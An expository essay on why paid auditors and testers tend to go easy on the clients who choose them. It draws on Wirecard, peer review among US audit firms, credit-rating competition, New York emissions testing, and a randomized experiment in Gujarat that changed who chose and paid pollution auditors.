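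Shortly before the German payments company Wirecard collapsed, KPMG carried out a special investigation of accounts that EY had audited. EY said that Wirecard's managers had deceived it. But KPMG's lead investigator told a parliamentary committee that his team had used ordinary audit methods, such as obtaining confirmations from third parties, according to Ehrmann and Prinz (2023) in *The auditing game*. Ehrmann and Prinz conclude that EY's audits had been too shallow. However, KPMG had a different task from EY. It had been hired to investigate suspicions, and anyone looking for a specific problem has an advantage over someone doing a routine check.

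### One audit firm reviewing another

For about 25 years, American audit firms inspected each other. Under a programme run by their professional body, a firm that audited public companies had another firm review its work every three years and publish an opinion. The firm under review could choose its reviewer and paid for the review, so reviewers had the same conflict of interest that auditors have with their clients.

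The reviewers' opinions nevertheless seem to have carried some information. In *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005), Hilary and Lennox found that audit firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after an unfavourable one. Clients may have taken the opinions seriously, or they may have noticed the same weaknesses for themselves. The result doesn't show how many faults the reviewers missed or kept quiet about.

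The largest firms had particular reason to review each other leniently, since there were only a few of them and each could expect to deal with the others again. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review as Andersen's client Enron was collapsing in an accounting scandal. One case can't establish that reviewers were colluding, and a review covers only a sample of audits, so it may miss a flawed one. The PCAOB's inspectors soon took over reviewing the audits of listed companies.

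Hilary and Lennox's result suggests that firms can lose business for bad work. Ehrmann and Prinz doubt that this punishment reaches the people who did the work. When Andersen broke up after its conviction in 2002, three of the four remaining large firms hired most of its partners and staff. Grant Thornton, a smaller competitor, took on 60 partners and 500 other employees. Experienced auditors were scarce, so rivals had more to gain by hiring Andersen's people than by punishing them. Many of those people had no involvement with Enron, so hiring them did not necessarily reward bad auditing.

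### Competing to please the client

Ehrmann and Prinz also distinguish between the audit firm and the local partner who handles a client. A dishonest client provides a small part of the firm's income and poses a large risk to its reputation, but it may be most of the partner's business. He can lose the client if he looks too deeply, while his colleagues bear most of the damage to the firm's reputation. He therefore has an incentive to do an audit that looks adequate and finds nothing.

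In one list of 84 large accounting scandals, auditors had reported only about 11%, while around half came to light through regulators. The auditors' share is close to what Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in their American cases. Such lists understate how often auditors catch something, because they leave out frauds that auditors stopped before they became scandals. If an audit partner fears losing a client, more competition between audit firms will make his position worse, because the client has more firms to switch to.

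Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market for decades, then a third agency, Fitch, took a growing share. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn compared industries where Fitch had grown more with those where it had grown less. Where Fitch had grown more, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

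Becker and Milbourn's evidence comes from comparing industries, and Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang argued in 2015 that these other differences explain the pattern and that competition did not inflate ratings. Even if they are right, a third agency didn't make the others more accurate. Fitch earned nothing by showing that a competitor's rating was too generous, and a borrower was unlikely to pay it to do so.

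The pressure to be lenient is easier to see in vehicle testing, where a car must pass an emissions test and its owner chooses the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state limited the price of a test, so garages couldn't easily compete by charging less, and leniency was one of the few other ways to attract customers.

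Garages with many competitors may test different cars from isolated ones, although the researchers could adjust for characteristics such as a car's age and model. Garages also lose customers whose cars they fail, which supports the researchers' explanation because it shows that owners punish strictness when they can go elsewhere. A false pass harms other people who breathe the air, and they have no say in which garage does the test.

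### Auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed who chose and paid the auditors. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which kept the old arrangement.

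In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund. They fixed the fee at a level meant to cover the cost of proper measurements, which was more than factories usually paid. Independent engineers returned to some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

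Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most.

Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more truthfully for factories in the new one. They could evidently measure pollution correctly when they had a reason to, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest or more competent people. It didn't depend on rivalry either, since auditors didn't examine each other's reports and gained nothing by exposing a colleague's.

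Because every auditor in the new system faced the same package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Central payment and random assignment stopped factories from rewarding a false reading with future work. The higher fee let auditors do the measurements without losing money, and the repeat visits made it risky to invent numbers. These parts may also depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could have stayed at home and made up his readings if there were no repeat visits. If repeat visits had been the only change, he might still have shaded his readings to keep a client, as long as the risk of being caught was small enough.

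The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, and the reports became more accurate after that. This is partial evidence that the bonus helped, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the engineers really did come back. To separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat visits and the accuracy bonus, the researchers would have needed to test all sixteen combinations, with only about 30 factories in each. To test whether rival auditors added anything, they would have needed still more groups, in which a second auditor measured the same chimney and earned a reward for proving the first one wrong.
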